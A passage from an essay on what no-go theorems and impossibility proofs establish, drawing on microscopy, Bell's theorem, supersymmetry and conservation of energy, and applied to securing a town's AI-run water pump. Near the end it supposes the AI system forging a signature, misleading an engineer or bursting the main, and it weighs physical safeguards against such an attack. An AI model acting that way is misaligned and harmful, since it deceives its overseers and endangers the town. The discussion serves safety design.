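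Abbe's calculation is still correct for each spot, but it limits the image only if neighbouring molecules glow at the same time. Stefan Hell used a second beam to switch off the molecules around the edge of each spot, so that only those near its centre could glow. Eric Betzig and others made a few scattered molecules glow at a time and found the middle of each blur. If a blur has a spread of 100 nanometres and the camera collects 100 particles of light from it, the error in locating its middle is about 100/√100, or 10 nanometres. Repeating this for thousands of molecules produces a picture far sharper than Abbe's limit seemed to allow. Hell, Betzig and William Moerner shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

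### What a no-go theorem establishes

A no-go theorem shows that a goal conflicts with a set of physical assumptions expressed in a particular mathematical framework. The contradiction alone doesn't determine whether to give up the goal, an assumption or the framework. In *No-go theorems: What are they good for?* (2021), the philosopher Radin Dardashti therefore argues that physicists have often been wrong to abandon research because of such theorems, which are more useful for identifying ways forward.

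An impossibility proof can sometimes be avoided by changing the mathematical framework it assumes. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that the symmetries of space and time can't mix, except in a trivial way, with those that relate different particles. Their proof used the standard mathematics of symmetry. Other physicists then used a broader mathematics and arrived at supersymmetry, which does mix them. Nobody has found evidence that supersymmetry occurs in nature, so this way around the theorem may exist only in the mathematics.

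Michael Cuffaro, in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective* (2018), adds that a theorem's significance depends on the question someone is asking. Bell's own no-go theorem, from 1964, shows that no theory in which influences travel only locally can explain certain correlations between distant particles. This matters to someone asking what the world is like, but it doesn't prevent an engineer from building a classical machine that reproduces the same statistics, because the machine's parts can exchange signals before producing their outputs.

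An attacker has the same freedom as Cuffaro's engineer. The town's theorem settles whether any commands can push the pressure past six bar in the model, but a saboteur is looking for any way to burst the main.

Dardashti's advice needs some adjustment for engineers, though, because they can often make an assumption true, while a physicist can only drop it in thought and then check whether it holds in nature. If the governor's proof assumes that no second pump feeds the main, the town can remove the connection and weld the pipe shut. The proof then excludes more than before, because one way around it has become physically harder.

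### Limits that have held

Unlike the claims in these cases, some claims of impossibility have held up so far. Conservation of energy is a strong example. Inventors have tried for centuries to build machines that give out more energy than they take in, with every incentive to succeed, and all have failed. In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine such proposals.

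The principle of conservation of energy has also survived a serious challenge from within physics. In beta decay, a radioactive nucleus emits an electron, and in experiments some energy seemed to disappear. Niels Bohr was prepared to accept that energy is conserved only on average. In 1930, Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen particle carries the missing energy away, and in 1956 experimenters announced that they had detected the particle, now called the neutrino.

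This record is much better evidence than a few years without an attack on a cipher. Every engine, chemical reaction and particle collision tests the conservation of energy, and a significant exception would have shown up in many places at once. The principle also has a theoretical basis in Emmy Noether's 1918 proof that energy is conserved whenever the underlying laws stay the same over time. That condition is also a premise, and it causes complications for the expanding universe as a whole, but none that would let a machine run without a source of energy.

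Greater intelligence does not help an AI system break this limit. But physical laws like this one permit most of the actions people want to prevent. Forging a signature, misleading an engineer and bursting a pipe are all consistent with the conservation of energy, and Landauer's bound is far too loose to restrain the town's AI system.

Engineers can sometimes design a system so that a physical law does exclude the harm. The town could have the pump fill an open tank 50 metres above the streets and let the water run down into the street main, instead of connecting the pump to the main directly. When the water was still, its pressure at street level would be about 4.9 bar, set by the 50-metre height. If the AI system ran the motor too fast, the tank would overflow and the pressure in the streets would stay almost the same, without relying on a signature, gauge or governor. The arrangement wouldn't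 protect the pipe between the pump and the tank, and a valve slamming shut in the street could still cause a surge.
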